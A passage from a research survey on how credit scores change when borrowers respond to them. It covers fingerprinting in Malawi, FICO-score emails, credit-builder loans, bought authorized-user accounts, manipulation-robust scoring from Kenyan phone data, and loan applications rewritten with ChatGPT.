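This result is uncertain. Before the course, 7 percent of loans to the selected small groups had large late fees, compared with 11 percent for the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the comparison of final payments does not adjust for it. The margin of error also depends on differences between only seven branches, too few for the usual tests to be reliable. In a second comparison, of each group with its own earlier record, the share of later loans more than two months late fell by 6 percentage points, but by then groups had been able to change their members.

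In larger groups, which Genesis calls communal banks, repayment did not change measurably. The bureau reported only on the group as a whole, so one member's effort made less difference to the record. These groups also had little room to improve, since about 1 percent of their loans had been more than two months late.

The course affected borrowing from other lenders too. It made members of small groups 10 percentage points more likely to start taking loans elsewhere, and members of communal banks 12 points more likely. The share of outside loans with a missed payment fell by 24 points among small-group members with a late payment in their Genesis history, and by 1 point among those with a clean history. This suggests that the riskier clients responded most, but the course also changed who took outside loans, so the comparison mixes a selection effect with a change in behavior.

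The course may have made things worse for some borrowers. Communal bank members who had taken three or fewer loans from Genesis borrowed more elsewhere, and the share of their outside loans with a missed payment rose by about 5 percentage points. De Janvry and colleagues suggest that the bureau may have given new borrowers access to more credit than they could manage.

### Malawi: fingerprints and past defaulters

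In rural Malawi, a borrower who defaulted could sometimes get another loan by using a different name. Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested whether fingerprinting would change how farmers repaid their loans. They worked with a government-owned lender that financed seed, fertilizer and other supplies for growing paprika. The average loan was $117.

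The experiment covered 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs. Every club heard a talk saying that the lender would refuse future loans to defaulters and might offer larger ones to people who repaid. In a randomly chosen half of the clubs, the team then took each farmer's fingerprint and showed that a computer could identify a member from a thumb scan. Since both halves had heard the threat, the difference between them measures the effect of making it more believable.

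Fingerprinting had no clear effect on who got a loan. Loan officers approved fingerprinted farmers at about the same rate as others and did not monitor them differently. In the end, 1,147 farmers borrowed.

To find out who responded, the economists built what they describe as essentially a credit score. They fitted a regression on the 563 borrowers who had not been fingerprinted to predict the share of the loan each would repay by the due date, then used it to rank all the borrowers. Personal characteristics such as age and past late payment explained only 5 percent of the variation in repayment. Adding the farmer's locality and the week of the club visit raised this to 46 percent, so the score mostly reflects where people farmed.

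Among the riskiest fifth of borrowers, fingerprinting raised the share of the loan repaid by the due date by 51 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 26 to 75). Two months after the due date, fingerprinted farmers in this fifth had repaid an average of 92 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who weren't fingerprinted. The estimated effect in the next fifth was 6 points and could easily be zero. In the three safest fifths, the estimates ranged from zero to a fall of 8 points, which the economists think may be due to chance. Across all borrowers, fingerprinting raised the on-time share by 7 points.

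The way Giné and colleagues built the score could exaggerate the result. If a few control clubs had a bad season, the score would place their whole area in the riskiest fifth, and fingerprinted farmers nearby would look better by comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a score that ignored location and got similar results. They also split the control group at random 1,000 times, each time using one part to build the score and the other for the comparison. The effect in the riskiest fifth remained clearly above zero.

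It is harder to tell what these farmers did differently. They seem to have borrowed about $18 less and used about $45 more of seed, fertilizer and other paid inputs on their paprika, where the average was $51, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. A farmer who sold the fertilizer instead of using it could more easily avoid repaying, because the paprika buyer passed the farmers' earnings to the lender, which deducted the repayment.

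The experiment lasted one season, so the lender had not yet used the fingerprints to refuse anyone, and farmers were responding to what they expected the lender to do. The effect would probably fade if they later found that the lender still gave loans to defaulters, and it might grow if they saw the lender refuse some.

### United States: an email about the score

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports the US experiment, which studied 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a student-loan company. The borrowers already had credit scores, and the emails only told some of them that they could view them. The experiment did not make records more reliable or give lenders new information. The study came out in 2021, but the details here are from the 2019 working paper.

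In June 2015, Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website, along with two reasons for the score, such as a short credit history or an overdue account. It sent quarterly emails about the service to a randomly chosen 90 percent of the customers in the study and none to the rest. For privacy reasons, the emails did not contain the score, so customers had to log in to see it.

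After a year, 12 percent of the customers who were not sent the emails had looked at their scores on the site, and the emails raised this share by 8 percentage points. The main comparison leaves out a smaller group whose emails stopped after three quarters.

| Outcome after one year | Without emails | Effect of sending emails | Effect on people who looked because of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an account at least 30 days late in the past six months | 17.5% | −0.7 points | −9.0 points |
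| Average FICO score | 676 | +0.7 | +8.2 |
| Had a score above 620 | 82.2% | +0.4 points | +5.1 points |

The 0.7-point fall in late payment is a reduction of about 4 percent. For the last column, the researchers divided each effect by the increase in the share of people who looked. For late payment this gives

−0.73 ÷ 0.081 ≈ −9.0 percentage points

with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −14 to −4. The calculation assumes that the emails did nothing for people who did not go on to look. But 48 percent of recipients opened at least one email, and a message from a lender might remind someone to pay a bill. If so, the figure of 9 points is too high. Three versions of the email had much the same effect, which suggests that the wording mattered little. This does not rule out a reminder effect, because all three versions came from the lender and could have reminded people to pay.

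In this case, people in the second-lowest tenth of starting scores, from 600 to 638, responded most. Their late payment fell by 3.2 points, compared with an average of only 0.4 points in the other nine tenths. In the lowest tenth, two-thirds of the people with overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late, compared with one-third in the tenth above. Many of them may have lacked the money to pay on time.

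A survey after the first year suggests one reason for the change. About 11 percent of respondents who had not received emails overestimated their scores, and the emails reduced this share by 3 percentage points. The emails did not improve general financial knowledge. Fewer than 1 percent of the customers answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

The effect on late payment was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, although scores remained slightly higher. People whose emails had stopped early did about as well a year later as those who still received them. They may have made one lasting change, such as setting up automatic payments.

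The credit records do not show savings or unreported debts. Some borrowers may have paid their cards on time by running down their savings or falling behind on rent. Their scores would improve even if their households were no better off.

### Lower losses and a weaker score

If the riskiest borrowers improve most, a lender loses less money, but its old score separates good borrowers from bad ones less well. The table uses the Malawi results to show how large this effect could be. It estimates the share of borrowers in each fifth who had not fully repaid by the due date, by combining the study's averages with its estimated effects and assuming that half of each fifth gave fingerprints.

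| Predicted risk | Late without fingerprinting | Late with fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 75% | 21% |
| Second | 45% | 29% |
| Third | 17% | 17% |
| Fourth | 12% | 18% |
| Safest fifth | 11% | 19% |
| All borrowers | 32% | 21% |

These figures imply an AUC of about 0.80 without fingerprinting and about 0.53, close to guessing, with it. The score still ranks the farmers in the same order, but most of those it ranks as risky now pay on time. A lender that judged the score by its AUC would conclude that it had failed severely, even though late payment fell by a third that year.

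Fingerprinting probably did not cause all of this drop. The economists fitted the score to the borrowers who were not fingerprinted, so it would predict less accurately for any other group even if fingerprinting had no effect. The higher rates of late repayment in the two safest fifths may also be due to chance. If fingerprinting had left the three safest fifths unchanged, the AUC for fingerprinted borrowers would be about 0.60.

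None of the three studies tests this loss of separation directly by comparing the AUC with and without the incentive. The Malawi study comes closest, estimating how the effect of fingerprinting varies with predicted repayment. Among farmers who were not fingerprinted, a 10-point difference in predicted repayment corresponds to a 10-point difference in actual repayment, because the economists fitted the score that way. Fingerprinting shrinks the actual difference by about 8 points, to 2. Like the AUC of 0.80, this estimate is less reliable because the score predicts better for the borrowers used to fit it. The economists have posted their replication data, so the AUCs could be compared directly using individual borrowers' records.

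The US emails had too small an effect to change the AUC much, since they prevented late payment by only about 1 in 25 of the people who would otherwise have paid late. FICO scores also rise gradually when someone starts paying on time, so an updated score can recover some of the accuracy that an old one loses. The Malawi score could not adjust like this because it used only facts about the farmers from before the loan.

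Doctors face a similar problem when they act on a prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time, fewer high-risk patients develop low blood pressure, and the model appears to have overstated their risk. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyze a simplified case with two types of patient, in which doctors begin treating only the high-risk type. In this case, a subsequent fall in the model's AUC means the treatment has helped, and a rise means it has done harm.

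A lender that charges only its riskier borrowers more could see the harmful version, in which defaults and the AUC both rise. But the medical rule does not apply to fingerprinting, which is used on both safe and risky borrowers. The AUC would also fall if safe borrowers defaulted more often, so a lender needs to check the default rate in each score band.

Even those rates can mislead a lender that forgets why they changed. In the table, farmers in the riskiest fifth pay late about as often as those in the safest fifth. The lender might conclude that the riskiest farmers no longer need fingerprinting and stop, saving about $1.44 for each farmer. Up to three-quarters of those riskiest farmers might then pay late again.

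## Products that raise a credit score

People can buy products designed mainly to raise their credit scores. Some take out a small loan just to create a record of payments, and others pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account. If enough people buy higher scores without becoming more likely to repay, the scores will predict default less well. The evidence that this has happened is weak, partly because the available tests could easily have missed it. In the main experiment, a credit-builder loan did not raise scores on average and led some borrowers to fall behind on other debts.

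### A loan that provides no cash up front

*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) studied a credit-builder loan from St. Louis Community Credit Union. The credit union puts $600 into a locked account. The customer makes 12 monthly payments of about $54, and each payment immediately releases $50 into the customer's ordinary savings account. Someone who makes every payment pays about $648 and gets back $600. The credit union takes no risk, so it does not check applicants' credit.

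The credit union reports the loan to the bureaus as an ordinary installment loan, the category that includes car loans. On-time payments build a good record, but a payment 30 days late stays on the record for seven years. About 40 percent of study participants who took the loan paid late at least once.

A higher score can save a borrower far more than the $48 fee. A calculator on Fair Isaac's website showed an interest rate of 16.1 percent on a four-year new-car loan for people scoring 500 to 589 and 10.2 percent for those scoring 620 to 659.

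### The experiment in St. Louis

Between October 2014 and February 2015, the researchers recruited 1,531 credit union members who were interested in the loan. About four-fifths had a FICO score, and their average score was about 560, compared with about 700 nationally. More than 60 percent of the members already had an installment loan, and 64 percent had less than $54 in their accounts at the credit union.

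The researchers let a randomly chosen half of these people open the loan immediately and told the rest to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education first. Staff often waived this requirement, and only six people started the course, but the requirement still discouraged many people from taking the loan. Within 18 months, 30 percent of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12 percent of the second. Because the groups were random, any later difference in their scores should come from the 18 extra loans per 100 people.

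Average scores in the first group ended up 1.9 points lower relative to the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −7 to +3. Burke and colleagues describe this as a precisely estimated zero, but it is the effect of easier access to the loan. The effect of the loan itself on someone who took it because of the easier access is

−1.9 ÷ 0.178 ≈ −11 points

with an interval of about −41 to +19. The loan could therefore have raised these people's scores by a useful amount or lowered them considerably.

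The researchers then used a machine-learning method to look for groups that easier access had affected differently. The effect differed most clearly by how much installment borrowing people already did, measured by their open loans and recent applications for credit. Easier access raised the scores of people who did little of this borrowing and lowered the scores of people who did a lot. The size of the difference varies between the May 2019 draft, the October 2020 draft and the published study. The table gives the effect of easier access in points, with approximate 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

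| Version | Groups compared | Less installment borrowing | More installment borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues, May 2019 | No installment loan, or at least one | +8 (−4 to +20) | −5 (−11 to +1) |
| Burke and colleagues, October 2020 | Lowest and highest thirds, after six months | +23 (+9 to +37) | −13 (−25 to −1) |
| Burke and colleagues, 2022 | Lowest and highest thirds, after six months | +15 (+1 to +29) | −17 (−29 to −5) |

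The estimates agree on the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the method. The 2022 figures imply that the loan raised scores by about 80 points in one group and lowered them by about 95 in the other. These are large effects for a product that ties up $54 for a few minutes each month. By 18 months, the researchers could no longer find a difference between the two groups.

Payment records suggest that the loan hurt people who were already borrowing because it led them to miss more payments. Among the third of people with the most installment borrowing, easier access to the loan increased missed payments by 0.22 standard deviations, mostly on other debts. This is an outcome effect, and their lower scores correctly reflected it. Among the third with the least installment borrowing, more people ended up with both an installment loan and a credit card or similar account, a mix that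 the FICO formula rewards. That part of the gain is an input effect, because the new loan on their record can raise their score without any change in how they repay.

### Whether the scores still predicted default

Burke and colleagues checked how well each person's score a year into the study predicted missed payments at about 18 months. If the loan distorted scores, those scores should have predicted less well in the group with easier access to the loan.

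In the May 2019 draft, the researchers concluded that predictive power was intact. Scores were about equally accurate in both groups, whether or not people had been borrowing beforehand. The October 2020 draft was more cautious because it looked separately at the thirds with the least and most installment borrowing:

| Installment borrowing beforehand | AUC with easier access | AUC with the extra step |
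|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Highest third | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The lower AUC in the highest third may be a sign of distortion, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. In the published study, Burke and colleagues moved these tests to an appendix and said they could not draw firm conclusions from the data.

The test was weak because only about 18 in every 100 people had the loan as a result of the easier access. Suppose the loan had turned those people's scores into random numbers and left everyone else's alone. Only the other 82 percent of scores would still carry information, so the AUC in the highest third would have fallen from 0.89 to

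0.5 + 0.82 × (0.89 − 0.5) ≈ 0.82

A more realistic loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect in a study of this size. By the same calculation, the loan would have had to destroy about 70 percent of the information in those people's scores to cause the entire fall to 0.84, so chance probably accounts for much of the fall.

The test also counted late payments on the credit-builder loan itself, which were more common in the group with easier access. Burke and colleagues think this made the scores in that group look slightly more accurate than they were. Six months may also be too short for some borrowers to fall behind on payments.

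### What taking the loan reveals

A credit-builder loan could make scores more informative if the people who choose it are already improving their finances. Among people with the same starting score, those who took the loan later scored about 11 points higher than those who did not. Burke and colleagues attribute this difference to selection because they found no effect of the loan on average. But the interval for the loan's effect extends to +19 points, so the loan could have caused the whole difference.

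If the researchers are right about selection, taking out a credit-builder loan is a good sign, but credit bureaus do not identify these loans to other lenders, who often treat a new installment loan as a sign of higher risk. The researchers propose a separate category for credit-builder loans. A scoring model could then give them their own weight, but that weight would need regular checking because, as with the high-cost UK loans, it would depend on who chose to borrow.

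The results may not apply to other score-improvement services. Rent reporting, for example, records a bill that the tenant already has to pay, so it should not strain the household's budget as a new monthly payment can.

### Buying a place on a stranger's credit card

In the United States, a cardholder can add an authorized user, who may spend on the account but is not legally responsible for the debt. The account's full history then appears in the authorized user's credit record, including the years before they were added. For example, if a mother has paid a card on time for 20 years and adds her 20-year-old daughter, the daughter's record can show all 20 years of payments.

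*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that companies began selling this benefit to strangers in 2007, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer paid a fee, and the company passed part of it to a cardholder with a good record. The buyer did not receive the card or the account number, so they could not spend on the account.

Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much a buyer's score could rise. They built their own scoring model and applied it to 232,467 credit records from June 2003. A score of 25 on the model's 0-to-100 scale means that a person ranks above a quarter of the population. The economists then added to every record an imaginary card with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and a perfect payment history since March 1987.

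The card raised scores by an average of 6.9 points. For people with no more than two accounts of their own, the average score rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, but only 7.9 percent of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. Buying a place on a card therefore helped people with few accounts the most, and did much less to cover up recent missed payments. These estimates are close to an upper limit, because the economists chose an unusually good card.

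### Why Fair Isaac could not simply ignore these accounts

Regulation B, a federal rule, requires lenders to consider the history of a spouse's account on which the applicant is an authorized user, if that history is available. But card issuers generally reported all authorized users without marking which were spouses, as the rule allowed, so a scoring model could not count spouses and leave out strangers.

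Fair Isaac changed its formula because major lenders were worried about companies that inflated scores in this way, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*. A former Fair Isaac manager blamed the card issuers, which could have asked how each authorized user knew the cardholder. Lenders then objected that the new formula would make it harder to comply with Regulation B, the personal-finance blog Consumerism Commentary reports. Fair Isaac restored authorized-user accounts and said it had found a way to reduce the effect of piggybacking, but it kept the method secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it works. VantageScore excluded authorized-user accounts.

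Leaving these accounts out of a scoring model reduces its accuracy only slightly. Avery and colleagues refitted their model without them and tested it on loans that people opened in the following six months. The model's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell from 57.1 to 57.0. This statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who fall below that score. Accuracy generally fell more for people with short records, about whom a model has little other information.

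These data show how useful authorized-user accounts were before companies began selling places on them, so they cannot be used to measure how much purchased places damaged prediction. The economists also could not count the buyers. A lender would find it hard to notice a small number of buyers. Suppose 1,000 people have a score at which 5 percent default, and 60 buyers with a 15 percent risk of default join them. The default rate would rise only to 5.6 percent. With 500 buyers, it would reach 8.3 percent.

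### Scores that fall after a mortgage

Mortgage applicants have a strong reason to raise their scores briefly, because the score at application can affect what they pay for years. Economists looked for temporary score increases among Florida borrowers who took out mortgages between 2005 and 2008. They first used 51,591 loans from nine large lenders to estimate how much the cost of a mortgage fell as the score rose. The reduction was largest among low scorers and close to zero above about 730.

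They then followed the scores of a separate group of borrowers for two years after the mortgage. If people had raised their scores only to get a cheaper loan, the scores should have dropped back afterward, with the biggest drops where the reward had been largest. The results generally fit this prediction, even after the economists allowed for the starting score, the loan terms and missed mortgage payments. A fall among low scorers is notable because low scores normally tend to rise toward the average.

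Financial trouble could produce the same pattern. Florida house prices collapsed during these years, and lenders charged low scorers more as the risk grew, so the people with the most to gain from a higher score were also the most likely to run into difficulty. Missed mortgage payments capture only part of that difficulty, since a borrower may fall behind on credit cards first. The result is also hard to reconcile with the check by Rajan and colleagues, who found that sudden drops after a subprime mortgage were more common among high scorers.

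The economists did not use score changes from before the application, because people preparing to buy a home may improve their finances permanently. Researchers could still learn from those changes by linking them to later defaults. If a 40-point gain in the three months before the application was only temporary, applicants with that gain should default more often than others who had the same score on the day they applied.

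## Borrowers who change the data they are scored on

Phone records and the text of a loan application are among the easiest credit-score inputs for a borrower to change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes the practice of buying a place on a stranger's credit card, which requires a fee and a willing cardholder, but anyone can send more text messages or ask a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph.

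In an experiment in Kenya, a scoring rule's typical error was 23 percent larger when people could see the rule. In a simulation with US loan applications from 2007 and 2008, rewriting the applications with ChatGPT cut a lender's return from 23.9 to 14.5 percent. The return recovered to 20.6 percent once the lender refitted its model. Neither study observed people altering their data to get an actual loan. The evidence that people do this comes mostly from interviews with Kenyan lenders.

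### Loans based on phone records

In Kenya, 32 percent of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, according to World Bank figures cited in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026). The phone company Safaricom and a bank launched an early product, M-Shwari, in 2012. It offered loans of about $1 to $500 and scored people on their calls and airtime purchases. Some newer lenders use apps that read a customer's text messages. M-Pesa, Safaricom's payment service, sends an alert after every transaction, so a lender can reconstruct much of a person's finances from the messages. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), lenders in Africa now widely use this kind of data, partly because credit bureaus in most sub-Saharan countries cover so few people.

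Earlier research found that call records help predict who will repay a small loan. But borrowers can change much of this data within a week, and some have a reason to. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which raising their loan limit was among the five main reasons people saved money in digital accounts. Saving for this reason makes them safer borrowers only if they leave the money there after their limit rises.

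### A scoring rule that allows for the reaction

Björkegren and colleagues developed a way to choose a scoring rule that takes people's reactions into account. They write x(0) for a person's behavior when nothing depends on it, such as the number of calls and texts in an ordinary week. A linear rule gives each behavior a weight, and β is the list of weights. Changing behavior has a cost that rises with the square of the change:

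cost = ½ (x − x(0))ᵀ C (x − x(0))

The matrix C records how hard each behavior is to change, and it can differ from person to person. People who know the rule keep changing their behavior until one more step would cost as much as it gains them, which happens at

x(β) = x(0) + C⁻¹β

Doubling a weight doubles the change, and doubling the cost halves it. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit the outcomes y using x(0). The robust estimator instead chooses β₀ and β to minimize the average of

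(y − β₀ − βᵀ[x(0) + C⁻¹β])²

so it judges each possible rule on the data that people would produce in response to it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, reach the same remedy for cases where the cost of manipulation is known. (The second author is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law.)

Suppose a lender sets credit limits by the number of calls a person makes each week. Faith makes 20 calls and can safely borrow $20, while Otieno makes 10 and can safely borrow $10. On these data, a limit of $1 per call is exactly right. Faith has no time for extra calls. Otieno can make m extra calls, but he dislikes the effort as much as losing m²/20 dollars of credit limit. At $1 per call, he makes 10 extra calls.

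| Rule | Faith's calls | Otieno's calls | Faith's limit | Otieno's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per call, before anyone reacts | 20 | 10 | $20 | $10 |
| $1 per call, after Otieno reacts | 20 | 20 | $20 | $20 |
| $6.25 plus 50 cents per call, after Otieno reacts | 20 | 15 | $16.25 | $13.75 |

The robust rule, in the last row, is wrong by $3.75 for each borrower, whereas the original rule is now wrong by $10 for Otieno. The robust rule would do worse than the original if nobody reacted. The lender also has to avoid refitting it to the new data, because $2 per call would fit perfectly and Otieno would respond by making even more calls.

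The damage comes from the difference in how easily the two borrowers can add calls. If Faith could add them as easily as Otieno, both would make 10 more, and the lender could correct both limits by subtracting $10. If only Faith could add calls, the reaction would widen the gap between them, and a rule of about $3.82 plus 62 cents per call would give both the right limit. Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that manipulation can improve predictions in this way when the people who find it easiest are the ones the lender wants to identify.

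### The experiment in Nairobi

The researchers tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that imitated digital credit. The app ran in the background and recorded details such as the timing of calls and texts, but not their content. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, the app instead paid people if their phone use resembled that of a certain type of person. For example, it paid up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for looking like a high earner. A survey at enrollment recorded participants' actual characteristics.

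To measure how hard each behavior was to change, the researchers first offered people small payments for one behavior at a time, chosen at random. Each US cent offered per text led to about 25 extra texts a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Incoming messages and calls were generally harder to change than outgoing ones. Manipulation was 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile as for those at the 10th.

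The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.07 cents for each incoming text. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. It also replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening.

In the final stage, some participants knew only what type of person the app was meant to identify. Others saw the weights and had a calculator that showed what different behavior would earn. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error), combining the rules for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

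| Rule | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. The researchers put the increase with the robust rule at about 8 percent, but they compared the disclosed robust rule with the secret standard rule. That comparison suits a lender that would otherwise keep a standard rule secret. The robust rule's own error rose by 13 percent when it was disclosed, from $3.80 to $4.31, which is the relevant increase for a lender that could use the robust rule in secret.

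These results are a weak guide to the size of the effect in real lending. Even before anyone reacted, the three-input rule explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and less than 1 percent of that in intelligence. It did much better for phone activity, which the researchers had calculated from phone use. The typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. People who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, both of which the rule rewarded, but both changes could be due to chance. The comparison of the two disclosed rules uses fewer than 500 weekly observations.

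Real borrowers also have more time to learn and more money at stake, which could make manipulation worse. But a real lender may use many more inputs and would rarely publish its weights. The experiment also has no data on repayment, so it cannot show whether people who alter their phone use default more often than others with the same score.

A lender may not be able to run such an experiment to find out which inputs are easy to change, so the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and staff at the Nairobi research center, to predict the responses. These people ranked the behaviors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 between the predicted and measured difficulty of changing them, but they thought manipulation was easier than it was.

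All these figures come from the 2020 paper. The researchers have since revised it as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

### What Kenyan lenders say about their models

Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months in 2025 among people who build and use credit-scoring models in Nairobi, and conducted 32 interviews with 30 of them. Lenders there often give a doubtful applicant a very small loan instead of a refusal, then raise the limit if the person repays. Several interviewees worried about borrowers who learn how to raise their limits this way.

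A data scientist at a large bank said customers had worked out that using their accounts more often raised their limits. In response, the bank restricted its internal score to 15 percent of the final score, with the credit bureau score making up the other 85 percent, so a customer who gains 100 points on the internal score gains only 15 overall. The bank also checks what the customer can afford. Like the robust rule, this approach puts less weight on the input that is easier to change, but the bank seems to have set the weights by judgment. It may also be giving up useful information, since the same interviewees complained that bureau data in Kenya are incomplete.

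Another lender, a start-up that the study calls Moonshot, looks directly for signs of manipulation, such as one phone sending 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common in rural areas and among poorer people in cities, so a check like this can also penalize honest applicants whom the lender says it wants to reach.

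Some inputs change without any effort by the borrower. Phone companies reissue numbers that have been inactive for a while, so a new owner can inherit a previous owner's bad loan record. One engineering manager described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had taken digital loans.

Other failures could look like manipulation. Moonshot's first model relied mainly on how much money passed through a person's accounts, and only about 20 percent of the loans were repaid. The company had expected people with large cash flows to repay a loan of a few dollars easily. It concluded that these people did not mind the small penalties and paid their other lenders first. If that is right, the data were accurate, but the company had misunderstood what large cash flows meant for repayment.

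The Hustler Fund, a government lending program, shows how hard it is to judge a scoring input by the default rate. According to the engineering manager, the fund left out betting and account turnover, two inputs that other lenders consider important. A human rights group later reported default rates of up to 68 percent. Leaving out those inputs could have raised defaults, but so could the president's earlier announcement that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, which gave borrowers less reason to repay.

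Bank staff also complained that models with excellent test results led to poor lending. They measure accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus 1. One product manager had seen models with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 (an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.93) followed by default rates of 15 to 30 percent. The Gini, like the AUC, measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so such a high Gini does not imply the default rates of 3 to 6 percent that Mwesigwa and colleagues suggest should normally accompany it. A lender that accepts everyone will have the same default rate whatever the model's Gini. To find out whether the models had stopped working, the bank would have to recalculate the Gini on the new loans.

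The interviews are good evidence that lenders consider manipulation a real problem and change their models because of it. They contain no figures on how many borrowers manipulate their data or how well those borrowers repay.

### How manipulation changes a model's coefficients

A lender that refits its model after borrowers have reacted may be able to detect a change from the new coefficients. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy analyze a model with one input, x, in which the log odds of repayment are a + bx. The lender estimates a and b on unmanipulated data and uses them to set interest rates. Borrowers can then raise their reported x at some cost.

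If the unmanipulated input had any power to predict repayment (b > 0), refitting on the manipulated data will provably lower the intercept, the slope or both. With the old coefficients, the model would overestimate the chance of repayment for everyone who had inflated their data.

In the simplest case, every borrower raises x by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 2, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. Someone whose true x is 4 has log odds of 3, or a 4.7 percent chance of default. With x recorded as 6, the old model predicts 1.8 percent. Refitting lowers the intercept from 1 to 0 and leaves the slope unchanged, which fully restores the lender's accuracy, although every borrower has spent effort on raising x.

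Risky borrowers often have more to gain from manipulating their data. In the model of Gamba and Hennessy, the interest rate falls fastest for people who start with a low chance of repayment, so they manipulate more. Suppose borrowers with a true x of 0 report 2, while those with a true x of 4 report it honestly. Their log odds of repayment are still 1 and 3. The line through the new data has a slope of 1, twice the old one, and an intercept of −1. The slope is steeper because risky borrowers now look more like safe ones, but a lender that looked only at the slope might conclude that the input had become more important.

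The slope can also fall if some risky borrowers inflate their data and others do not. People with the same reported x then have different levels of risk, so the reported x is less informative.

Both coefficients stay the same only if b = 0, meaning that the honest input did not predict repayment at all, and a lender would have no reason to use such an input. This exception also holds only if, among people with the same true x, those who manipulate it are as likely to repay as those who don't. If reliable people found it easier to raise x, as in the version of the example where only Faith can add calls, even a useless input could start to predict repayment.

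Dropping a manipulated input is not a stable solution in this model either. Once the lender ignores the input, borrowers stop inflating it, and it becomes useful again. Gamba and Hennessy find cases where the lender does best by giving the input more weight than unmanipulated data would justify. This can happen when manipulation is all or nothing and the input is highly predictive. The extra weight leads every borrower to manipulate by the same amount, and the lender corrects for it by lowering the intercept. Predictions improve, but borrowers waste effort on manipulation. These results come from theory and numerical examples, without data on actual borrowers.

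### Loan applications rewritten by ChatGPT

Rewriting a loan application with a chatbot takes almost no effort. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated how this could affect lending, using 231,144 loan requests posted on Prosper between April 2007 and October 2008. At the time, applicants could write up to 4,000 characters about themselves and their plans, which gave investors some of the soft information that a credit record lacks. Investors funded 19,484 of the requests, and 35 percent of those loans defaulted.

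The researchers asked a ChatGPT model to rewrite the descriptions to be clearer and more compelling and to make the applicant sound trustworthy. They showed US adults a sample of 120 requests in both versions. The rewriting raised willingness to lend by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 4.5.

The next model chooses loans to maximize the lender's return. The table shows how it performed on loan requests that were not used to fit it. The false positive rate measures how often the lender approves loans that go on to default.

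| Text the lender sees | Return | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.9% | 0.750 | 6.8% |
| Rewritten, with the lender's model unchanged | 14.5% | 0.742 | 15.1% |
| Rewritten, with the model refitted on rewritten text | 20.6% | 0.750 | 12.2% |
| None, using a different kind of model | 14.4% | 0.741 | not given |

Cong and colleagues call the second row "small-scale adoption", but all the requests in that test were rewritten. The row is better understood as the loss to a lender that has not responded after every applicant's writing has changed. If only one applicant in ten used ChatGPT, the loss would probably be much smaller.

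The return fell by more than 9 percentage points even though the AUC barely moved. One likely reason is that the rewriting made most applicants look safer, which has little effect on their ranking but lets more future defaulters past the cut-off. The lender also wrongly rejected slightly fewer good loans than before, which fits this explanation. A lender could correct this part of the loss by lowering the intercept or raising the cut-off.

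ChatGPT also made applicants' descriptions more alike, both among those with good credit and among those with bad credit. Adjusting the model's intercept does not fix this, because it cannot distinguish two people who used to write differently and now submit nearly identical text.

It is unclear how much information the rewritten text still contains. Cong and colleagues say the return recovered to 20.6 percent because the lender relied more on hard information, such as credit grades. But the model that used only hard information earned 14.4 percent, so greater reliance on it does not by itself explain the other 6 points. The rewritten text may still be useful, because it keeps facts such as the applicant's income and the purpose of the loan. The gap could also arise because the 14.4 percent figure came from a different type of model. Running the main model without any text would help settle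 the question.

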